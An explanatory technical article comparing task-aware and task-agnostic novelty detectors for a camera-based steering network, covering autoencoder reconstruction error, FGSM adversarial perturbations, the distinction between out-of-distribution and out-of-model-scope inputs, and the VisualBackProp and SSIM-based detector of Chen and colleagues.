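# Task-aware and task-agnostic novelty detection: whether a detector that ignores the network's prediction misses adversarial inputs

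## How novelty detectors work and what adversarial inputs are

A novelty detector, or monitor, runs alongside a neural network, scores every input, and raises an alarm when the network's prediction should not be trusted. It is useful because a neural network returns an answer for any input of the right size. A network trained to steer on photographs of Californian roads will also return a steering angle for a photograph of a kitchen, and that angle will look like any other. An alarm lets the car slow down, switch to a simpler and safer controller, or hand control to a person.

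A task-agnostic detector computes its novelty score from the input and the training inputs alone, so the score doesn't depend on what the network does with the image. A task-aware detector also uses information about the network or its task, such as the network's internal features, its prediction, or an estimate of its error. The choice may matter most for adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the prediction wrong and which can look no different from normal ones.

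The running example here is the steering network that Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020) used at Yale in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It takes a road image 60 pixels high and 160 wide, which in greyscale is a list of 9,600 brightness values, and outputs a single number, the steering angle. Five convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to pick out edges and shapes, feed three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, and a last unit outputs the angle. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted angle and the angle at which the driver held the wheel.

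### Turning an autoencoder into a detector

The most familiar task-agnostic detector for such images is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed version. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes one for 60×160 images. The 9,600 brightness values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, pass through layers of 64, 16 and 64 units to a final layer of 9,600. The network therefore has to rebuild each picture from 16 numbers. That is too few to describe an arbitrary picture, but enough to roughly describe pictures that vary in only a few ways, such as where the road bends and where the lane marking lies. Training finds a code for those variations. A picture that varies in some other way does not fit the code, so the network rebuilds it inaccurately.

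The reconstruction error measures how wrong. For an image $x$ with $K$ pixels and a rebuilt copy $\hat{x}$, the usual choice is the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(x[k]-\hat{x}[k]\right)^2$$

Here $K$ is 9,600. An error of 0.01 means a typical pixel in the copy is off by about a tenth of the range from black to white.

To build the detector, an engineer trains the autoencoder on the same images that trained the steering network, then runs those images through it and records the error of each. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these errors, so 360 of 36,000 training images would exceed it. On the road, the autoencoder reconstructs each new frame, and the detector flags any frame whose error exceeds the threshold. Neither training nor detection uses the steering angle, so the same detector could monitor a network that does a different task,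 such as counting trees.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used this method for a robot that navigated by camera. They monitored the input because the usual ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, such as comparing the predictions of several networks, may be inaccurate on inputs far from the training data. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline controller. When the autoencoder flagged the camera image as novel, the robot returned to cautious driving and could safely collect new training data.

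Richter and Roy also warned, as Chen and colleagues note, that their test environments, mostly hallways, were highly structured, and that pixel-by-pixel error would work poorly where the training images vary more, as they do on real roads. The Yale group had this problem with a set of more than 45,000 images from driving in Mountain View, California. The autoencoder produced blurry copies of both familiar roads and unfamiliar scenes, so it was hard to separate the two with an error threshold.

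Autoencoders, particularly the variational autoencoder (VAE), are nonetheless among the most common ways to build a novelty detector, according to *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025). A VAE's encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training penalizes distributions that stray far from a standard bell curve. The novelty score is usually still the reconstruction error.

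Reconstruction-based novelty detection is much older than deep learning, and its early form was tied more closely to the task than the modern one. In 1992 Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, gave a small driving network a second set of outputs, which rebuilt the 30×32 camera image from the same hidden units that produced the steering command. Reconstruction error and steering error had a correlation of 0.92 along a quarter mile of road that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street. The correlation is high, but it comes from one stretch of road and from natural novelty, with no attacker involved. Pomerleau's score was task-aware because it depended on the driving network's own features. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, used reconstruction as a classifier by itself, expecting an autoencoder to rebuild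 examples of the familiar class accurately and other examples badly. Richter and Roy's autoencoder was also separate from the network it protected.

### Measuring how well a detector works

The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that a detector flags. An input can be called acceptable because it comes from the same distribution as the training data or because the network predicts it correctly. Under the first definition, the 99th-percentile threshold sets the rate at 1% on the training images. The rate will probably be somewhat higher on new images of the same roads, since the autoencoder was not trained on them. Even 1% is high for a car, because at 20 camera frames a second the detector would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average.

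In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) fit their novelty scores on 90% of the training recordings and choose the threshold on the other 10%. They keep related frames on the same side of the split, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and separating them would make the detector look better than it is.

A detector's false alarm rate means little without its catch rate, the share of bad inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and it equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad input above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.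 Advani and colleagues tested a novelty score for a network that maps nearby lanes, counting a frame as bad if the average error in the matched lanes exceeded half a metre. One version of the score reached an AUROC of 0.729, so a random bad frame outscored a random good one about 73% of the time.

In that test, "bad" meant a wrong map. The same score could have had quite a different AUROC if "bad" had meant an unfamiliar scene. Advani and colleagues treat their novelty score as a measure of how atypical a frame is and do not claim that it gives the probability of failure.

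### Small changes that spoil a prediction

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network's prediction wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the shortest perturbation $r$ that would make an image classifier assign a chosen wrong label to $x + r$, where $x$ is the original image, while keeping every pixel in the valid range. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered version that the network misclassified but that was hard to tell from the original. Other networks with different designs or training data also misclassified many of these images.

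A steering network predicts an angle rather than a class label, so an attack succeeds when it shifts the angle by more than a tolerance that the engineer has to choose.

The simplest attack in wide use is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

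In the running example, $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered one, and $y$ is the correct steering angle. The network's weights are $\theta$, and $J$ is its loss, here the squared error of the angle. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ is a list of 9,600 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function replaces each number with +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss, or −1 if darkening it does. The amount by which every pixel's brightness changes is $\epsilon$.

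The attacker needs the weights to compute the gradient, so this is a white-box attack, but it takes only one backward pass through the network. If $p(x)$ is the predicted angle, the gradient of the squared error $(p(x)-y)^2$ is $2(p(x)-y)\nabla_x p(x)$, so when the network already steers slightly too far to the right, the attack pushes it further right.

Chen and colleagues show one road image for which the network correctly predicts a steering angle of 0 degrees. After FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.001$ it predicts 26 degrees, though the two images look identical. This single example is probably a favourable one, since for their training procedure they picked $\epsilon = 0.02$ as a value that changed the prediction consistently. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel and, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If the steering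 network's inputs run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, and saving the altered image as an ordinary file would round it away, whereas a change of 0.02, about five grey levels, would survive. An attack as small as 0.001 therefore has to alter the numbers after the camera has digitised them.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of pixels. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 9{,}600$, that is $9.6m$, nearly ten times the effect of turning one average pixel from black to white. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all weights were equally large, its typical effect would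 be about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or roughly $0.1m$, a hundred times less. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, and the attack's results support this. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%.

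Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks have this weakness even with random weights, before any training, so it does not depend on a flaw in the training data either. Their theorem covers two-class networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen much. For a typical input with $d$ values, one gradient step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ changes the network's decision with probability at least 0.95. For 9,600 values, that step is around 1% of the length of the image vector, up to a constant factor that depends on the architecture.

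### Three senses of "looks ordinary"

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. For example, images from an indoor model track are OOD for a network that learned on public roads. Whether an FGSM image is OOD depends on how strictly one defines the term. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) count adversarial examples as a shift in the distribution of inputs, but they also note that most OOD detection research looks for new kinds of object instead. People usually say that an adversarial image looks ordinary, but they use that phrase in three senses, and an image that looks ordinary in one sense may not in another.

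The altered road image looks ordinary to a person, but human eyesight is a poor guide to what a network can handle. Szegedy and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. When they added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large left the digits perfectly readable, but the classifiers under attack got none right.

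An input can also look ordinary to a statistical model of images, meaning that the model gives it a high probability or reconstructs it with little error. This need not match what a person sees. Chen and colleagues compared a road image with two altered copies, one with added noise and one brightened. The noisy and bright copies had nearly the same mean squared error from the original (91.7 and 90.6), but they scored 0.64 and 0.98 on an index designed to follow human perception, where 1 is a perfect match. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes the image improbable under the model but has no bearing on collisions.

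Whether the altered image counts as improbable also depends on the statistical model. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. If they are right, a perfect model of road images might give the altered image a very low probability even though no person can see anything wrong with it, but an autoencoder with a 16-number code is far from perfect.

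Finally, an image can be ordinary in the sense that it produces internal features and an output similar to those that training images produce. Even a pattern that a person sees as pure noise can meet this standard. According to *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), a classifier may label such a pattern as a real object with high confidence. A saliency map, a common tool for inspecting what a network does with an image, shows which pixels contributed most to the prediction. The Yale group's detector relies on a saliency method that combines the coarse feature maps of the deep layers with the finer ones of the early layers. The resulting map highlights the edge of the lane when the network was trained on real steering angles, but not when it was trained on random ones.

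The attacked steering network outputs 26 degrees, a normal angle for a sharp bend, and the image looks normal to a person. The prediction is wrong because this road doesn't call for a sharp turn. A task-agnostic detector computes its score from the image alone, so the question is whether it can flag an image that someone has changed only enough to make the prediction wrong.

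## Two meanings of "novel": unlike the training data, or beyond what the network can handle

Whether a detector should flag the attacked road image depends on which of two kinds of novelty the engineer wants it to detect. An input has distribution novelty if it is unlike the training data, whatever the network does with it. It has task-relevant novelty if it differs from the training data in a way that makes the network's prediction wrong or unreliable. An ordinary road under a purple sky has distribution novelty, but it has task-relevant novelty only if the sky disrupts the network's steering prediction.

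Researchers have studied the two meanings side by side for about a decade. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed one score for both problems, the probability that a classifier gives to its most likely class. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a shift between two populations of inputs, such as day and night images, from the question of where a particular network is reliable. Even without a shift, a network may fail on rare inputs because a finite training set covers them poorly.

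Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that OOD detection is only a stand-in for catching errors, based on the belief that a network can handle whatever its training data contain. They conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it stops. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) independently reached the same position in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also propose detecting whatever the deployed model gets wrong.

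### The scope of a network

Guérin and colleagues start with a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs and an oracle $\Omega$ that gives the right answer for each of them. The scope of a network $f$ is the set of inputs on which it agrees with the oracle:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Any other input is out-of-model-scope (OMS). The perfect OMS monitor $m_f^*$ outputs 1, an alarm, on exactly those inputs. The perfect OOD monitor $m^*$ instead raises the alarm outside $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$, the set of inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data:

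$$m_f^*(x) = \mathbf{1}[x \notin \mathcal{D}_f], \qquad m^*(x) = \mathbf{1}[x \notin \mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

Exact agreement makes sense for class labels, but no steering network matches the driver's angle to the last decimal. In the running example, the condition therefore has to become $|f(x) - \Omega(x)| \le \tau$ for some tolerance $\tau$. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, the attacked image is out of scope because the network's angle is off by 26 degrees. The right tolerance depends on what the prediction is for. For camera-based aircraft landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that an error of more than two pixels in locating the runway's corners can shift the estimated position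 by hundreds of metres.

The perfect OMS monitor is specific to one network, which is why it has the subscript $f$. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with attacks on two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps of the FGSM kind while keeping the total change to each pixel under a limit. The transformer correctly classified 0.4% of the images altered to fool it, while the ResNet correctly classified 68.0% of the same images, not far below its 74.2% on clean ones.

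So for at least two-thirds of those images, a detector should raise an alarm if the transformer is deployed but not if the ResNet is. A detector that takes no information from the deployed network must give each image the same score in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. It can still be right for the network actually in the car.

### Four kinds of road image

Suppose the steering network was trained on dry Californian roads. Most frames, such as one of a gentle bend at midday, will resemble the training data, and the network will steer correctly on them, so neither perfect monitor will raise an alarm.

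On another familiar road, a strip of fresh tar runs beside the lane marking, and the network steers along the tar. The steering angle is wrong even though the training set contains many tar strips. Guérin and colleagues call this an in-distribution error. A perfect OOD monitor would not flag this input, because it resembles the training data.

Now suppose snow covers the fields but not the road. The training data contained no snow, but the lane marking is visible and the network outputs the right steering angle. The network has generalised, so the perfect OOD monitor raises a needless alarm. If snow covers the road as well, the network will probably steer wrongly and both monitors will raise an alarm, though the OOD monitor would do so whatever the steering angle.

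A photograph of a kitchen belongs in the same category as the snow-covered road, because no steering angle is right for it. Similarly, an image from a novel class, one the classifier wasn't trained to label, can't be a case of successful generalisation because any label the classifier gives it is wrong.

A successful attack, by definition, produces a wrong prediction. Researchers disagree about whether the attacked image is unlike the training data, and some have changed their usage. Guérin and colleagues include attacked images among their out-of-distribution sets. In the runway-detection study *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, give attacks as an example of in-distribution errors.

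*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) also treats images altered by small attacks on a classifier as in-distribution. In its supporting test, OOD detectors rarely flagged CIFAR images after PGD had changed each pixel by at most 1/255, or one intensity level. This is weak evidence, because the detectors may be bad at noticing this kind of unfamiliar image.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion, that adversarial examples as a group differ statistically from the training data. The two findings are compatible because a test on a large batch of images can detect a difference too slight to show reliably in a single image. A monitor in a car, however, has to judge each frame separately.

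Some adversarial inputs are in-distribution by any definition. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues searched among computer-rendered 3D objects and found images that fooled object-recognition networks even though they came from the networks' training distribution, so a perfect OOD monitor would accept them.

Attacks can also fail. When Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks, against the transformer, it still classified 50.8% of the altered images correctly. A perfect OMS monitor would accept the correctly classified images. But they point out that an operator may want to hear about failed attacks for security reasons, and they score detectors both on finding altered images and on finding errors. The OMS standard is arguably too narrow here, because someone tampering with the camera feed is worth knowing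 about even if the car still steers correctly.

### Counting the errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

An invented example shows how far apart the two targets can be. Take 10,000 frames, of which 9,000 are familiar and 1,000 are not:

| | Correct angle | Wrong angle |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar frames | 8,550 | 450 |
| Unfamiliar frames | 400 | 600 |

A perfect OOD detector flags the 1,000 unfamiliar frames and nothing else. It catches 600 of the 1,050 errors (57%) and rejects 400 correct predictions. Its false alarm rate is zero if a false alarm means flagging an in-distribution frame, and 4.5% (400 of 8,950) if it means flagging a correct prediction. Its AUROC is 1 for telling unfamiliar frames from familiar ones, but 0.76 for telling wrong predictions from right ones, counting ties as half.

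Adding 200 successful attacks that count as familiar brings the total to 1,250 errors. The detector still catches 600, so the share it catches falls to 48%. If the same 200 images counted as unfamiliar, it would catch 800, or 64%. The images and the network are the same in both calculations, so the whole gap comes from the definition of "familiar".

These figures depend heavily on the 450 errors on familiar roads. If a better network made only 45, the perfect OOD detector would catch 600 of 645 errors, or 93%, before any attack. Adding the 200 familiar-looking attacks would lower this to 71%. OOD detection is therefore a good substitute for error detection when the network is nearly always right on familiar inputs and nobody is trying to fool it.

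Guérin and colleagues did this kind of count on real images. Their familiar data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each dataset with nine OOD sets. Three contained novel classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained copies attacked with FGSM, PGD or DeepFool, which looks for a very small change that moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary. This makes 27 OOD sets, and with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, 54 scenarios.

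The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector by using that information as its output. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it flagged. Even for novel classes the median recall was below 0.93, and it was lower for corruptions and attacks. Its precision, the share of flagged images that the network got wrong, was always 1 for novel classes but substantially lower for corruptions and attacks.

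The simulated detector had the list of attacked images and flagged them all, so every error it missed was on a clean test image. The result for attacks therefore does not show that OOD detectors miss adversarial images.

There were plenty of those. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, used the same two architectures and the same source of trained weights, and report accuracies on clean images of 92–93% for CIFAR-10, 88–89% for SVHN and 73% for CIFAR-100. If the network's error rate is $e$ on the clean images and $p$ on an equally large OOD set, the simulated detector has

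$$\text{recall} = \frac{p}{p+e}, \qquad \text{precision} = p$$

For novel classes, $p$ is 1, so recall is 0.93 when $e$ is 0.07 and 0.79 when $e$ is 0.27. For corruptions, $p$ is smaller. Guérin and colleagues report that brightening CIFAR-10 images by a factor of three cut a ResNet's accuracy from 93.7% to 55.2%, so $p$ is 0.448 and $e$ is 0.063. Recall is then 0.88 and precision is 0.45.

The same formula probably explains the lower recall for attacks. Guérin and colleagues ran the attacks at default settings, and the network would still have classified some of the altered images correctly, which lowers $p$. Stronger attacks would have raised this detector's recall. The experiment is good evidence that OOD and OMS are different targets, but it doesn't show whether a real detector, which isn't given the answers, would notice an attack.

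### Choosing a monitor by the wrong target

The choice of target also changes which real monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios. One, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the internal features that the training images produce and flags any image whose features fall outside them. It clearly had the highest recall when the target was the network's errors, but not when the target was OOD images.

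Jaeger and colleagues found something similar in a larger comparison, which measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. Two of the methods were the classifier's own top-class probability and the Mahalanobis distance, a leading OOD method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with photographs of quite different objects mixed in, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with an error rate of 18.5% against 20.8%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the top-class probability did better, at 0.98% against 1.6%.

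Across the whole study, OOD methods led mainly when the new images were far from anything in training. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites more recent studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at finding failures. All the monitors in these two comparisons are task-aware, because they use the network's features or outputs, so the results don't show whether task-aware detectors beat task-agnostic ones.

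Part of the problem, as *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) points out, is that the usual OOD tests count a false alarm when a detector flags a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Engineers make the same assumption, that familiar inputs are safe, when they build monitors. A ResNet in Guérin and colleagues' study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the standard procedure would still use those 127 as examples of safe inputs. When the researchers removed misclassified training images before fitting Outside-the-Box, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and its precision stayed at 0.68. The gain is small but consistent across the scenarios, and the change has no downside.

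### Where "familiar" ends, and who knows the right answer

A perfect OOD monitor needs a boundary around the in-distribution set, and nobody has a good way to draw one. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) imagines a runway photograph with an eagle in the top left corner. If the training set had no eagles, this picture could never have come from the training distribution, but the landing network should still handle it well. Counting the picture as in-distribution because it is close enough to the training images would require a definition of "close enough", which Valentin argues is extremely hard to give in pixels without relying on human judgement.

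Guérin and colleagues raise the same difficulty with brightness. A ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls gradually as brightness increases, to 80.4% at twice the original brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times, and no level clearly marks where the images stop being familiar. They argue that, strictly, only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution.

Some researchers respond by including the network in the definition of OOD. Valentin would call an input in-distribution if it has a true answer and if networks trained in slightly different ways give similar predictions and reliable uncertainty estimates for it. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) defines OOD by both the input distribution and the model. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) labels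 a test input OOD based only on whether the network's error exceeds 2.2%, so it uses "OOD" to mean OMS.

OMS has a sharper definition, at least once someone has fixed the tolerance, but applying it requires the true answer, so Dario and colleagues call the model scope purely theoretical. A car with access to $\Omega$ on the road would not need a steering network.

This objection doesn't apply to Guérin and colleagues' argument, because they propose OMS as a way to score monitors, and an engineer has labels when testing one. An attacked copy of a road image keeps the driver's steering angle as its label, since the road is the same.

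The objection is stronger when applied to setting the threshold. The autoencoder's 99th-percentile rule requires only the training images, whereas tuning a threshold to catch errors requires a collection of errors, and the most important ones may be errors that nobody has collected. Tuning can also produce a monitor that rejects every image. This happened in 116 of 864 experiments when Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by maximising F1, an average of precision and recall.

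### Knowing the task and looking inside the network

In their 2026 scheme, Dario and colleagues call a monitor OOD if it reads the input and OMS if it reads the network's features or output. The earlier paper by Guérin and colleagues treats OOD and OMS as two ways of scoring a monitor, whatever it reads. The earlier usage is better suited to comparing task-agnostic and task-aware detectors because it lets us ask how many errors a task-agnostic detector catches, a question that sounds like a category mistake under the 2026 scheme.

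The label "task-aware" also fails to distinguish knowledge of the task from knowledge of the deployed network. A detector could use a second steering network, trained separately on the same roads, to find the parts of the image that matter for steering, and check only those parts for novelty. It would correctly ignore snow on the fields. But it could miss a perturbation that an attacker computes from the deployed network's weights, because that perturbation may barely affect the second network, much as the images that fooled the transformer had little effect on the ResNet.

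A detector can also use the deployed network's features without accounting for how much each one affects the output. Outside-the-Box treats an unusual value the same way whether the feature barely affects the output or decides it. The features may also lack the information needed to recognize a novel input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that training a network to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from either.

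Valentin and colleagues try to use both sorts of knowledge in their landing system. They separate the network's internal features into content, such as runway edges, and style, such as haze, and discard a prediction when the network has found too little of the content it needs. They also call such inputs "out-of-model-scope", but Guérin and colleagues use the term differently. If the network represents the runway's edges clearly but still puts a corner in the wrong place, the input is in scope for Valentin and colleagues and out of scope for Guérin and colleagues. An attack that disrupts only the last step, from features to prediction, would produce this kind of error.

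## The argument for task-aware detection and the driving detector built on it

Chen and colleagues built the running example's steering network to test an argument for task-aware detection. They wrote in 2020 that detectors that compare a new image with the training images can be "overly pessimistic" about an image on which the network would steer well, and "overly trusting" of one that resembles the training set but misleads the network. Such a detector could flag an image of a clear road because there is snow on the fields beside it, yet accept the attacked road image, which changes the steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees. They think catching attacks like this is arguably more important in a safety-critical system than avoiding false alarms.

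They attribute both mistakes to the variety of real roads and doubt that anyone can collect a dataset of everything a car might find unfamiliar. A network trained on sunny roads may steer badly on cloudy ones, even though the two look much the same to a driver.

A year earlier the same three researchers had a more modest aim. In 2019 Chen and colleagues wanted to know only whether an image was similar to the training images. They said explicitly that they were not trying to judge whether the steering angle was right, and that the network might well be right about an unfamiliar image. In 2020 the steering error itself became the novelty score:

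$$n(x) = |y - p(x)|$$

Here $p(x)$ is the angle that the network predicts for image $x$, and $y$ is the correct angle. Since $y$ is unknown on the road, a second network has to estimate $n(x)$. The score ignores the direction of the error, because steering 20 degrees too far left is as bad as steering 20 degrees too far right. It measures task-relevant novelty instead of distribution novelty.

The argument so far shows that resemblance to the training data and correct predictions don't always go together. It doesn't show that a detector will do better by using information from the network. For that, Chen and colleagues claim there is an "intrinsic tie" between what the network has learned to look for and how accurate it is, so an input that distorts the network's saliency map will also distort its prediction. If true, this would protect against false alarms, since a distorted map would always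 mean a wrong steering angle. Catching attacks requires the converse, that a wrong angle always comes with some change in the detector's input. Whether it does depends on how the saliency map works.

### How VisualBackProp makes a saliency map

The saliency method is VisualBackProp, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed as a debugging tool for steering networks. It reuses the feature maps that the network has already computed. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of these maps, and each map shows where in the image one filter responded and how strongly. VisualBackProp averages each layer's stack into a single map. Starting from the deepest layer, it enlarges the averaged map to the size of the preceding layer's averaged map and multiplies the two position by position. It repeats this with the product and each earlier layer's map until it reaches the size of the input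 image, then rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1.

The deep maps contain mostly what matters for steering, but they are coarse. The shallow maps are sharper but include more irrelevant detail. Multiplying the maps leaves a pixel bright only if the responses around it were strong in every layer.

Making a map took 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics card, compared with 24.6 for an older method with similar results, so a car could easily make one for every frame. On road images, the maps highlighted lane markings but not lines painted across the road, although the network was trained only on images and steering angles.

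Bojarski and colleagues also show a sharp turn where the network was off by about 21 degrees and the saliency map highlighted poor visual cues, which fits the idea that saliency is tied to accuracy. Another example fits less well, because the left lane marking disappears between two consecutive frames and the highlight jumps to the right one, yet the error is about 3 degrees in both frames (in opposite directions). These are single images, and Bojarski and colleagues point out that there is no standard measure of a saliency map's quality.

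The mathematics shows what the map leaves out. Bojarski and colleagues define the true contribution $\phi(X)$ of a pixel $X$ to the last convolutional layer, and prove what VisualBackProp computes instead:

$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P}\frac{a_e}{a_e+b_e}\,w_e, \qquad \phi_{\text{VBP}}(X) = c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

The pixel's value is $\gamma(X)$, and $P$ runs over all paths from the pixel through the convolutional layers. For each connection $e$ on a path, $w_e$ is its weight, $a_e$ is the activation of the neuron it leads to, and $b_e$ is that neuron's bias. The constant $c$ is the same for all pixels. VisualBackProp drops the weights, so a strongly active neuron can brighten the map even if its weights into the next layer are close to zero. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small when the filters are small.

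Both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer, so the three fully connected layers that turn the features into an angle in the running example have no influence on the map. For this reason, *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) states that it is "difficult to say" that the method finds the region that contributes to the output. An attack that works mainly through the fully connected layers could leave the map almost unchanged.

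VisualBackProp also avoids gradients because a pixel can have a large gradient and still contribute little. FGSM relies entirely on gradients, so the pixels an attacker exploits may not show up in VisualBackProp's map.

### The 2019 detector and structural similarity

The 2019 detector was an autoencoder with the same layers of 64, 16 and 64 units as before, but it rebuilt saliency maps instead of photographs. Cloud shapes and shop-sign colours don't affect steering, so a map that leaves them out should be easier to rebuild. Chen and colleagues expected that an unfamiliar scene would make the steering network produce a garbled map, which the autoencoder would rebuild badly.

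They also replaced the mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For a patch $x$ of 11×11 pixels and the matching patch $y$ in the rebuilt copy, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightnesses of the patches, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ their covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares the pattern of light and dark. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no correspondence and −1 means a perfect negative one.

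SSIM falls much more for random noise than for a brightness change with about the same mean squared error. In a patch with an average brightness of 120 on a scale of 0 to 255 and a standard deviation of 10, brightening every pixel by 10 gives a mean squared error of 100. The variances and the covariance don't change, so the second fraction stays at 1, and the first falls only to 0.997. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives about the same error, but it doubles the variance of the patch without changing the covariance, so the second fraction falls to about two-thirds.

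SSIM also suits autoencoders because they tend to place edges slightly wrongly. *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders* (2018), which studied defects in photographed surfaces, reports that per-pixel error gave these misplaced edges as much weight as real defects, making the two impossible to tell apart, while SSIM was less sensitive to small shifts. Road images are full of edges, so per-pixel error probably has the same problem with them.

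The change helped. Chen and colleagues trained the detector on the Udacity dataset of Mountain View images described earlier, then tested it on 500 other Udacity images and 500 from their own indoor track. The average SSIM between map and copy was about 0.7 for the Udacity images and almost 0 for the indoor ones, and the detector flagged all 500 indoor images. An autoencoder that used mean squared error on the saliency maps separated the two sets less clearly, and one that used it on the photographs did even worse. When the researchers added random noise to Udacity images, the version with mean squared error did not separate them from clean ones. The version with SSIM did, but by a smaller margin than for the indoor images.

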